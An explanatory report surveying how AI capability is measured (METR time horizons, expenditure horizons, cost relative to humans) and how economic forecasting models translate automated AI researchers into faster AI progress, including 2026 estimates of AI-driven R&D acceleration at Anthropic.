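The share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough is w. For a seven-hour task with w = 40%, a ten-minute model run and an hour of review, the average completion time is about 5.4 hours. An instant model would save only ten more minutes. Running ten copies could raise w, but reviewing ten drafts at an hour each would take the expert longer than doing the task.

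### Time horizons in late 2026

METR measured task length because, as Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025, agents seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with single steps, an idea close to serial reasoning depth. The metric deliberately excludes throughput. It also excludes the agent's running time, so a model that ran ten times slower would have the same time horizon unless it hit the test's time limit.

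METR runs each task six times and counts every run separately, so the horizon describes a single attempt. Counting a task as solved if any of the six runs succeeded would give a longer horizon. Among tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always solved a third and sometimes solved another third. If it solved the second group half the time, six runs would together solve about 66% of these tasks, compared with 50% for one run.

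Horizons grew quickly in 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting in January that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

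*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a leading model's horizon would reach 167 hours, or one working month, in the first half of 2027. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had projected late 2028 at the earliest.

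The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Human times are least certain for the longest tasks. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates.

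Equal ratios between time horizons don't always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, modeled how hard each of 228 METR tasks was for 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose with task length between two and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

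A horizon also depends on how much sequential reasoning the test allows. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model's 50% horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning. The tasks differ from METR's, so the gap between this horizon and a working week only roughly indicates how much written reasoning adds.

A program could check the answers to nearly all of METR's earlier tasks. The November update added some that require judgment, such as designing an evaluation that METR itself could use, and according to Faisal none of the AI designs was good enough. Faisal also cites a comparison by the author Ramez Naam, based on internal company data, of horizons at an 80% success rate. The horizon on real work was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while estimates from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Extra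 copies also help least on work that has no automatic check.

### The expenditure horizon

Agents have often outperformed people on small budgets and fallen behind on large ones. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two make equal progress. METR tried this metric on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

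METR first estimated what it costs for people to make training 1% faster. Two leading contributors said they had spent 142 hours on six improvements that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind each improvement in the contest. METR scaled the model's estimates up to match the contributors' own and got about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

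Six models then worked on the program as it stood in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and run experiments on 32 chips at once. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speedup that remained when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of them, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5, with a horizon of $2,300, made it about 1% faster.

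The raw results had looked better. Training times vary from run to run, and GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 versions of the program, so the best measured time was partly luck. METR therefore re-ran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of the gain that remained for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5, and would have rejected others as too closely fitted to the contest's target.

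The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' spending. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful but that cheaper experiments would hardly change the horizons, and the table supports this. If agents cost a quarter as much, they would compare with people as they would if human progress cost four times as much, or $10,000 per 1%, except that all the dollar amounts would be divided by four. Opus 4.8's horizon at that human cost is $14,400, so with cheaper agents it would be $3,600, barely more than it is now. The agent finds its improvements early and then stops making progress, so lower costs don't take it further.

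For the same reason, a second copy may add little. METR compares agents to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. A second picker of the same height would help gather those apples sooner but couldn't reach the higher ones.

The human estimate leaves out computing costs, while the agents' costs include them, but this probably matters little. The two contributors made 25 improvements between them, and each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips. If those improvements were typical in size, that spending adds only $150 to $200 to the cost of each 1%.

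The calculation doesn't include waiting time. At $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work. An agent that spent its $10,000 evenly over five days would take about 40 hours to spend the same amount. METR notes that one could calculate a horizon in calendar time instead, but the tester would then have to fix the budget for everything else.

METR lists other limits. The test measures agents working alone, and people working with agents might do much better than either alone. It suits problems on which progress is fairly steady, because occasional breakthroughs make both curves hard to estimate. If other agents have already improved the program, or a developer has trained its model on the same problem, the measured horizon will be too short. Some improvements in the March 2026 starting version came from AI.

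A related measure, the cost saving, takes into account when to stop using the agent. Suppose an agent makes a program 1% faster for $500 and 1.4% faster for $2,000, then makes no more progress. If people charge $2,500 per 1%, they would charge $2,500 for the first result and $3,500 for the second. The agent therefore saves $2,000 or $1,500, and the best plan is to stop it at $500 and have people continue. Its expenditure horizon is $3,500, well above the $2,000 it can save at most.

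### Cost relative to a human

Once an agent outperforms people at every budget, the two curves no longer cross, so the expenditure horizon has no finite value. METR's taxonomy suggests dividing the human's cost of reaching a given result by the agent's. Based on Epoch AI's time estimate, an engineer paid $150 an hour for 40 hours a week would have cost $12,000 to $102,000 to rebuild the gotree toolkit. That is 48 to 406 times the $251 that Claude Opus 4.7 spent. In hours of work, the agent was only 6 to 49 times faster.

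Even so, agents are getting more expensive to run, and researchers disagree about what this means. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that much of the recent progress comes from spending more compute on each task. Such progress can't continue for long, because an agent that costs more than a person has little economic value.

Ryan Greenblatt, co-author of the essay on slow corporations, replies that a model may cost more per task only because its tasks are longer. Suppose one model completes one-hour tasks for $10 each and its successor completes eight-hour tasks for $80. If people cost $100 an hour, both models cost 10% as much as a person. Greenblatt would call it inference scaling only if the successor cost a larger share of what a person costs, such as 50% if the eight-hour task cost $400. He suspected that most of the progress in 2025 was not inference scaling in this sense.

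Ord found in METR's cost data that a model's most economical budget, and the budget at which extra spending stops helping, could rise from one model to the next, even per hour of human work replaced. Greenblatt replied that the performance curves behind this finding come from cutting off runs that had a larger budget. An agent that plans to finish near the end of its budget looks useless if it is stopped halfway, but it might have worked differently if it had known the limit. METR's taxonomy recommends telling agents and people their budget and the scoring method.

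On METR's tasks, successful runs close to each model's horizon have typically cost far less than a person would, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. This supports Greenblatt, but the comparison leaves out failed runs. If a failure costs as much as a success, counting failures at a 50% success rate would roughly double the cost of a correct answer.

### Two models that trade places

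The choice of metric can decide which of two models looks better. Suppose a benchmark has one deep task and one shallow task. The deep task is a long chain of steps that no model can finish in a run of one million tokens. In a run of ten million tokens, model A solves it 60% of the time and model B 20%. On the shallow task, A succeeds in 10% of attempts and B in 20%, however long they run.

Each model may use ten million tokens per task, and a program recognizes any correct answer. We assume that a tenth of the tokens are new text, written at 50 tokens a second, and that the rest come from the cache. Each task then costs about $59 at GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 prices.

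| | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens per task | 10 million | 10 million |
| Cost per task | $59 | $59 |
| Copies | 1 | 10 |
| Longest chain of new text | 1 million tokens, 5.6 hours | 100,000 tokens, 33 minutes |
| How the final answer emerges | The run has only one | A program accepts any correct one |
| Model A's average score | 35% | 33% |
| Model B's average score | 20% | 45% |

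With one long run, A scores 60% on the deep task and 10% on the shallow one. With ten short runs, neither model can solve the deep task. On the shallow task, the chance that at least one of the ten attempts succeeds is 65% for A and 89% for B, so B does better.

A also needs fewer tokens per correct answer on the deep task, averaging 17 million compared with 50 million for B. On the shallow task, using short runs, B needs 5 million and A needs 10 million.

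The mix of tasks also matters. With single long runs, A scores higher than B only if more than 20% of the tasks are deep. If a tester could give each task the arrangement that suits it, A would again score higher on the original two tasks, by 63% to 55%. But the tester would need to know beforehand which tasks are deep.

### What a score needs beside it

METR's taxonomy generally avoids recommending one metric over another. The following list is a synthesis of the evidence on budgets, copies and teams, not an existing standard. Anyone who publishes a capability score could state:

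- the total number of tokens, counting every copy and every failed attempt
- the longest chain of dependent steps, or the elapsed time if nobody recorded the chain
- the number of copies, and whether they could communicate
- how a program or person chose the final answer
- the money spent, including experiments and human checking

Leaving out any of these can mislead a reader. In the example, both arrangements use the same number of tokens and cost the same, so a reader also needs the number of copies and the length of the chain to see why the ranking changed.

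The method of choosing an answer matters just as much. Without the checking program, a user who picked one of the ten short answers at random would be right on the shallow task 10% of the time with A and 20% with B, or 5% and 10% averaged over both tasks. Money belongs on the list because token counts don't reflect how GPT-6 Astra's higher price affected its advantage, or that most of the spending on NanoGPT went to experiments.

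Elapsed time is easier to record than the length of the chain and shows how long someone had to wait, but it depends on the server. Evaluators should record both when they can.

### Does anyone need a single number?

Few people will read five extra figures for every model, and a single number can have more influence than a table. Nguyen and Fithian describe how METR's chart of time horizons drew comparisons with Moore's law and the curve of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide, and how it helped build support for slowing AI development. People can easily picture hours of human work and remember a doubling every few months.

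But no such number can measure capability in general. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree does for heat. METR's data, for example, has a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

A single number makes most sense for a particular user. METR's taxonomy includes an expenditure-adjusted score, which weighs the result against its cost using the user's own values. Suppose two companies each value a solved task at $1,000 and can match the arrangement to the task, using one long run for deep tasks and ten short runs for shallow ones, at $59 either way. If half of the first company's tasks are deep, model A is worth about $566 a task to it and model B about $488. If only a fifth of the second company's tasks are deep, A is worth about $582 a task to it and B about $695. The first company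 should therefore choose A and the second should choose B.

A single number can also track progress over time if test conditions stay the same. METR's doubling time barely changed under ErnestScribbler's different assumptions, although the horizons did. But a trend in single runs is a poor guide to progress at a laboratory whose gains come from running a thousand copies, and switching from one long run to many short ones could make progress appear to speed up or stall even if the model stayed the same.

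## How do forecasting models turn more automated researchers into faster progress?

Once AI systems can do the work of an AI researcher, a laboratory could run thousands of copies, and the time horizon of a single run gives little idea of how fast the laboratory's research would go. Forecasters estimate the rate of progress with small economic models that take the number of copies, their speed and the laboratory's computing power as inputs. Most of these models share one basic formula, but the same automated workforce can produce almost no speed-up or a hundredfold one, depending on a few uncertain parameters.

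### The basic formula

Research on AI software needs labor, which covers having ideas, writing code and interpreting results, and it needs compute for experiments. The models combine them like this:

growth rate of software = c · L^α · C^(1−α) / A^β

A is the level of the software, or how much a laboratory gets out of a given amount of compute. L is labor, C is experiment compute and c is a constant. As in Charles Jones's equation, β measures how much harder improvements get to find as software advances. α is the weight on labor. If α is 0.5, quadrupling either labor or experiment compute doubles the rate of progress.

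Labor depends on the number of researchers, N, and their speed, v:

L = v · N^λ

Economists use the parallelization exponent λ to discount the contribution of researchers who work at the same time. The discount applies to the number of researchers but not to their speed. A team that thinks twice as fast finishes the same sequence of steps in half the time, with no extra duplication.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and a laboratory replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast. The copies count as 30 × 30^0.7, or 324, times the original labor. Nine hundred copies at human speed do the same amount of thinking per day but count as only 900^0.7, or 117, times the original labor. If α is 0.5 and the laboratory buys no more chips, its software improves 18 times as fast with the fast copies and 11 times as fast with the slow ones. The ratio between the two grows as λ falls.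 At a λ of 0.4, the fast copies count as 117 times the original labor and the slow ones as 15 times.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also covers the period before full automation. It combines labor and compute in the same way and uses Amdahl's law for partial automation, so automating 90% of the work multiplies labor by up to ten and automating 99% multiplies it by up to a hundred.

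### The feedback loop

Better software lets the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, and those copies improve the software further. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) simulates this loop. The simulation starts when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Compute stays fixed from then on.

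Davidson and Houlden first estimate how much this workforce would speed up software progress on the day it arrives. Five researchers had guessed that overall AI progress would be between two and 20 times as fast, with an average of five. Software supplies about half of overall progress and chips the rest, so the paper converts that average to a tenfold speed-up in software. The same researchers' estimates of individual gains, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, imply a speed-up of 28 times. A third estimate, based on interviews about how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of the compute, is 21. The paper uses a range of two to 32, with a median of eight. α would have to be about 0.36 for 324 times the labor to give a speed-up of eight.

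The pace after the first day depends on the formula's exponents. If labor grows in proportion to the software level A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λα − β), so each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the last. With λ at 0.7 and α at 0.5, λα is 0.35. If β is 0.3, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last and progress accelerates. If β is 0.4, each takes 104% as long and progress slows down.

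Davidson and Houlden write this condition as a ratio, r = λα/β, where progress accelerates when r is above 1. They estimate r from past growth in research effort and software efficiency, so they don't have to measure λ and β separately. After adjusting the estimate by judgment, they get a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2. Their model still uses λα as an input to measure diminishing returns to parallel labor, but Forethought lists it as less important than the other inputs. For a given r, λα determines how quickly the pace changes but not whether progress speeds up or slows down. If r is 1.2, for example, each doubling takes 96% as long as the last when λα is 0.35, and 92% as long when it is 0.7.

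The simulation also needs a limit on how good software can get. The paper puts it at six to 16 factors of ten beyond the starting point, and r falls steadily toward zero as software approaches it. The results are:

| Progress, at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

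These are years of overall AI progress, so three of them require six years' worth of software progress. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one year would require a major paradigm change.

Most of the extra labor would come from more copies. The paper cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold rise in effective compute, or about six years of progress, might allow a thousand times as many copies, each considerably more capable and thinking four times as fast. That would turn 30,000 researchers at 30 times human speed into 30 million at 120 times. This is 4,000 times the labor without the discount for parallel copies, but only about 500 times with λ at 0.7. Neither figure includes the gain in capability.

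The simulation holds compute fixed, which makes it conservative, since companies would probably keep buying chips. But it also allows no pauses for people to understand new systems or check that they are safe, and its basic version allows no time for retraining. Davidson and Houlden call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

### Coding and research taste

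AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides research labor into coding, which carries out experiments, and *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The group earlier published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development.

The model first combines human and AI labor across many coding tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. It then raises the total to the power λ, which is about 0.5, so quadrupling the number of coders counts the same as doubling their speed. AI labor enters the formula as compute multiplied by an efficiency factor, with no separate term for speed. So 30 copies working at 30 times human speed count as 900 times the coding labor, which the formula reduces to a factor of 30. Applying the exponent only to the number of copies would give 164.

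Next, the model combines coding labor with experiment compute. Compute has diminishing returns too, with an exponent of 0.65, so ten times as many chips count as only 4.5 times as many. Labor can partly replace compute, up to a limit. With unlimited coders and no extra chips, the 90% range for the research speedup is two to 201 times.

Finally, the model multiplies the result by research taste. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Better taste has no parallelization discount and needs no extra chips, so it can speed up progress despite both limits. AI systems replace researchers whose taste is worse than theirs, and their own taste improves as software and training compute grow.

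Software progress can accelerate through taste alone if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. This happened in 38% of the December 2025 simulations. With median parameters, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20% longer than the last when only taste improved. AI Futures Project criticizes Davidson and Houlden's model for converting every improvement into a number of parallel workers, which it considers a much less natural unit than taste.

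The model's first major milestone is the Automated Coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff. The December version estimated the date of this milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizons, and the most important assumption was whether each doubling of the horizon comes faster than the last. When Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, replaced an accelerating trend with a steady one, his date moved five years later, to 2034. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves. λ is not among the parameters with the largest effects on either estimate.

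Diminishing returns still made a big difference to the forecast. With median parameters, the December model predicted a superhuman coder about five years later than the AI 2027 model had. The earlier model had left out the growing difficulty of software research and overestimated how much AI would help before full automation. Correcting these errors added about two of the five years. Including experiment compute in the model added another, and the rest came from slower assumed growth in chips and staff and from revised estimates of other parameters.

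### Dates from coding speed

The forecasters were unsure what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two more ways to estimate when one will arrive. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

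The uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder around May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the forecasters derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, moves the date to late 2027. Raising the threshold to 32, the full model's median, adds about four months to Kokotajlo's version.

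All three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because the same people chose the parameters for each method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

The August model also included a serial step that earlier versions had left out. A laboratory has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better training method, however many researchers it has. Adding this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought other such steps might still be missing, so he gave a 25% chance that the period after the Automated Coder would last at least six months, whatever the model predicted.

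### Can labor replace compute?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, extra labor is useless without a matching increase in compute. At σ = 1, which the basic formula assumes, extra labor always helps, but by less and less. Above 1, labor can largely substitute for compute. The AI Futures Model uses about 0.87.

The table applies different values of σ to the two workforces from the earlier example. It assumes that the chips stay the same and that labor and compute start with equal weight.

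| σ | 900 copies at human speed (117 times the labor) | 30 copies at 30 times human speed (324 times the labor) | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 41 times as fast | 110 | no limit |
| 1 | 11 | 18 | no limit |
| 0.87 | 7 | 10 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The advantage of fast copies over slow ones shrinks as labor becomes less valuable. At σ = 2.58, research goes 2.7 times as fast with fast copies as with slow ones. At σ = 0.5, it goes at almost the same speed with either, because both spend nearly all their time waiting for experiments.

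Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies shift heavily toward compute when it gets cheaper relative to salaries, they must find it easy to replace staff with compute. Compute did get much cheaper and the companies did shift, which gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

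Another version of the estimate allows for the possibility that useful experiments must grow as leading models grow. The input that matters could then be the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, and the cost of each has risen faster than salaries. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

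Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, one per company per year, and much of the data is rough. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this is equivalent to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They also lacked separate headcounts for researchers and filled in many salaries from job postings.

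The value of σ determines whether λ matters in the long run. For software progress to accelerate without limit on fixed chips, Whitfill and Wu show that:

- if σ is above 1, λ must be greater than β
- if σ is exactly 1, λα must be greater than β, which is Davidson and Houlden's condition
- if σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that new ideas get easier to find

In the last case λ has no effect, because compute limits the research no matter how well the copies cooperate. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, because progress could then accelerate without limit even with a constant number of human researchers. The AI Futures Model can still produce an explosion when σ is below 1, because research taste raises the value of each experiment.

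### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland's essay on slow corporations approaches the question without a formula. They imagine three companies with the same total compute for experiments.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | none above today's median | like a leading AI company | all world-class |

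AutomatedCorp represents a laboratory with 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times as fast as a person. That speedup includes a factor of three for working around the clock and some allowance for better coordination, so the copies would not have to think 50 times as fast as a person.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. The step up to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so they expect AutomatedCorp to be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp hardly any faster has to explain why today's labor force is special. Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than people. Those aliens could do the same thought experiment about a company like NormalCorp, and they would be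 wrong to conclude that faster researchers would hardly help.

The basic formula gives almost the same numbers. With λ at 0.4 and a labor weight of 0.55, which Greenblatt has suggested elsewhere, SlowCorp progresses about 12 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp about 20 times faster, even without counting the differences in talent. Most of AutomatedCorp's gain comes from its researchers' speed. Making them 50 times faster would alone speed up progress 8.6 times, while having 50 times as many would alone speed it up 2.4 times.

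But the symmetry between the two steps depends on σ. At σ = 0.5, with equal weights, SlowCorp would be 48 times slower than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp would be only twice as fast. So if NormalCorp already has about as much labor as its chips can use, losing researchers could slow it severely even though adding more would help little. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge this possibility but see no particular reason why returns should start to diminish at today's level.

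A commenter on the essay objected that companies have adapted their methods to the current ratio of staff to chips. In the commenter's view, a SlowCorp that had always had few researchers would have automated its experiments much earlier, so imagining one suddenly placed in today's world exaggerates the handicap. Greenblatt and Lifland had argued that the field coped with compute growing more than ten-million-fold since 2012, but the commenter replied that this growth was gradual.

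Another commenter pointed out that a thousand AI research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. A third complained that both sides were mostly guessing about how research divides. People who picture a long, narrow sequence of discoveries expect faster or more numerous workers to make little difference, while those who picture a wide tree with many ways around each obstacle expect a large speed-up. The commenter suggested simulating trees of different shapes, but one person who replied doubted that toy models would add much.

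### From merged code to research speed

Since 2025, AI companies have published figures on how much AI helps their staff. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it. Anthropic thinks this is also somewhat too high.

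In July 2026 METR's Thomas Kwa calculated how producing eight times as much code would affect a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with code, and that code and other work combine as labor and compute do in the basic formula. Under these assumptions, a researcher's output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

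This result hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. If code is useful only alongside other work, researchers will shift time away from coding, so AI must have made coding much faster (23 times as fast, at σ = 0.5) for them to produce eight times as much code. The time saved makes them 2.75 times as productive. If code easily replaces other work, they will spend nearly all their time coding. AI then need only have made coding about four times as fast for the same increase in code, and they are about three times as productive.

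The quality of the code makes a bigger difference. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. AI also tends to write longer programs for the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, ten programmers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (the figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6). Correcting for that as well lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also produce code they hardly need because coding is now easy and fun, which would lower the estimate further, but AI probably helps with work other than coding, which would raise it. Kwa settled on about 2.5, but some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

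These figures are for serial output, as if each researcher had become faster. By the basic formula, making every researcher 2.8 times as fast is equivalent to having 4.4 times as many researchers if λ is 0.7, or eight times as many if λ is 0.5.

Overall progress speeds up less than researcher productivity does, because AI assistance adds no chips. With Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up research 1.77 times, and doubling its speed would require making them 3.5 times as productive. Kwa thinks this explains most of the gap between his estimate and Anthropic's, because Anthropic's April 2026 estimate, which was well below a factor of two, was for its overall AI progress. Anthropic has not published its method, so he couldn't check.

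Measuring total progress instead of software progress alone could widen the gap further. If growth in chips supplies half of all progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and only the software half becomes 1.77 times as fast, total progress becomes just 1.4 times as fast. A laboratory could therefore have researchers who are almost three times as productive and still be far from doubling its overall pace.

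### A surprise in November 2026

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic still put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

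After studying the question at Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

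In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimate to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive one. By the same arithmetic as before, if chips supply half of progress, a 1.7-fold speed-up requires software progress to be 2.4 times as fast and researchers to be almost five times as productive. That is well above Kwa's July estimate.

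The forecasters then kept only the simulated histories that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up. In these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's entire research staff, was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development.

Lifland and colleagues' update depends heavily on one uncertain measurement. Selecting the simulations that match it makes sense if the model is sound and its parameters were off, but if the model itself is wrong, the selected runs are only its most extreme ones. They looked for the cause of the error but could not reach strong conclusions. If the true acceleration is a factor of 1.4, the figure METR gets when it includes other companies, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.3.

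### Which parameters are measurements?

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level | A direct count, which overstates useful output |
| Output of Anthropic's researchers with AI | 4 times | A staff poll |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | 2 times, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 | METR's analysis of benchmarks and private data |
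| Parallelization exponent λ | 0.4 to 0.7 | Judgment, supported by a measurement of 0.39 in chess software |
| Weight on labor α | 0.5 to 0.55 | Judgment |
| Elasticity of substitution σ | about 0, or 2.58 | Two analyses of the same 27 observations |
| Returns to software research r | 0.4 to 3.6 | Past growth in research effort and efficiency, adjusted by judgment |
| Value of top taste relative to median taste | 3.7 to 4 | Mostly judgment, with a survey of 12 people |
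| Remaining room for better software | 6 to 16 factors of ten | Mostly guesswork |

The direct measurements describe what AI has already done for a company's staff, but forecasters have to guess most of the numbers, including λ, that determine what a much larger automated workforce would do.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by two METR researchers and seven other economists, models how AI could accelerate its own development and reaches a similar conclusion. In METR's summary, the two researchers say the most uncertain link is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress. Progress might stall for lack of data, experiments or chips, or because AI gets better at research without getting better at anything else. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of these, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their parameter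 estimates very loose and a first draft.

They also list data that companies could release to narrow the uncertainty. Kwa's calculation shows how useful one internal figure could be, the share of time that Anthropic's researchers now spend on code. If that share is 17%, the elasticity between coding and other research work is about 0.5. If it is 50%, the elasticity is 1, and if it is 83%, the elasticity is 2.

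## Is there a limit to how many researchers can work usefully at once?

Every forecasting model with a constant parallelization exponent λ implies that enough researchers could make progress at any speed. If λ is 0.4, a hundred times as many researchers work 6.3 times as fast, and another hundredfold increase multiplies the speed by 6.3 again. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argued in July 2026 that this is implausible because only a limited number of researchers can do useful work at once, and raising that number takes more research.

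### Trammell's argument

Suppose the engineers at a robot factory need five years to double its productivity. With λ at 0.4, the formula implies that 35 trillion times as many engineers could do it in ten minutes. Trammell replies that no number of engineers could. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, and they probably need several rounds of this before the factory makes robots any faster. A sufficiently accurate simulator might let them test many changes at once, but without one, extra staff can't remove the wait between rounds.

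Trammell therefore adds an ingredient that he calls parallelization technology. It covers whatever lets people or machines divide research, coordinate the pieces and put the results back together. His example is Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. The Prove2Me platform, which kept track of the Fermat proof, would also fit the definition. The research effort that counts is whichever is scarcer:

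usable effort = min(research inputs, parallelization technology)

Under Trammell's limit, if today's tools let at most 50,000 researchers work usefully on a problem, a laboratory with a million AI copies gets no further than one with 50,000. The limit would remain even if chips and labor grew together. The AI Futures Model also limits what extra coders can achieve, but only because they run short of chips.

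The factory example shows that some limit must exist, but not whether a laboratory would reach it at a thousand researchers or a billion. Historical data may not help much. Trammell thinks that parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers mattered more than the limit on how many could work at once. If he is right, few fields have hit their limit.

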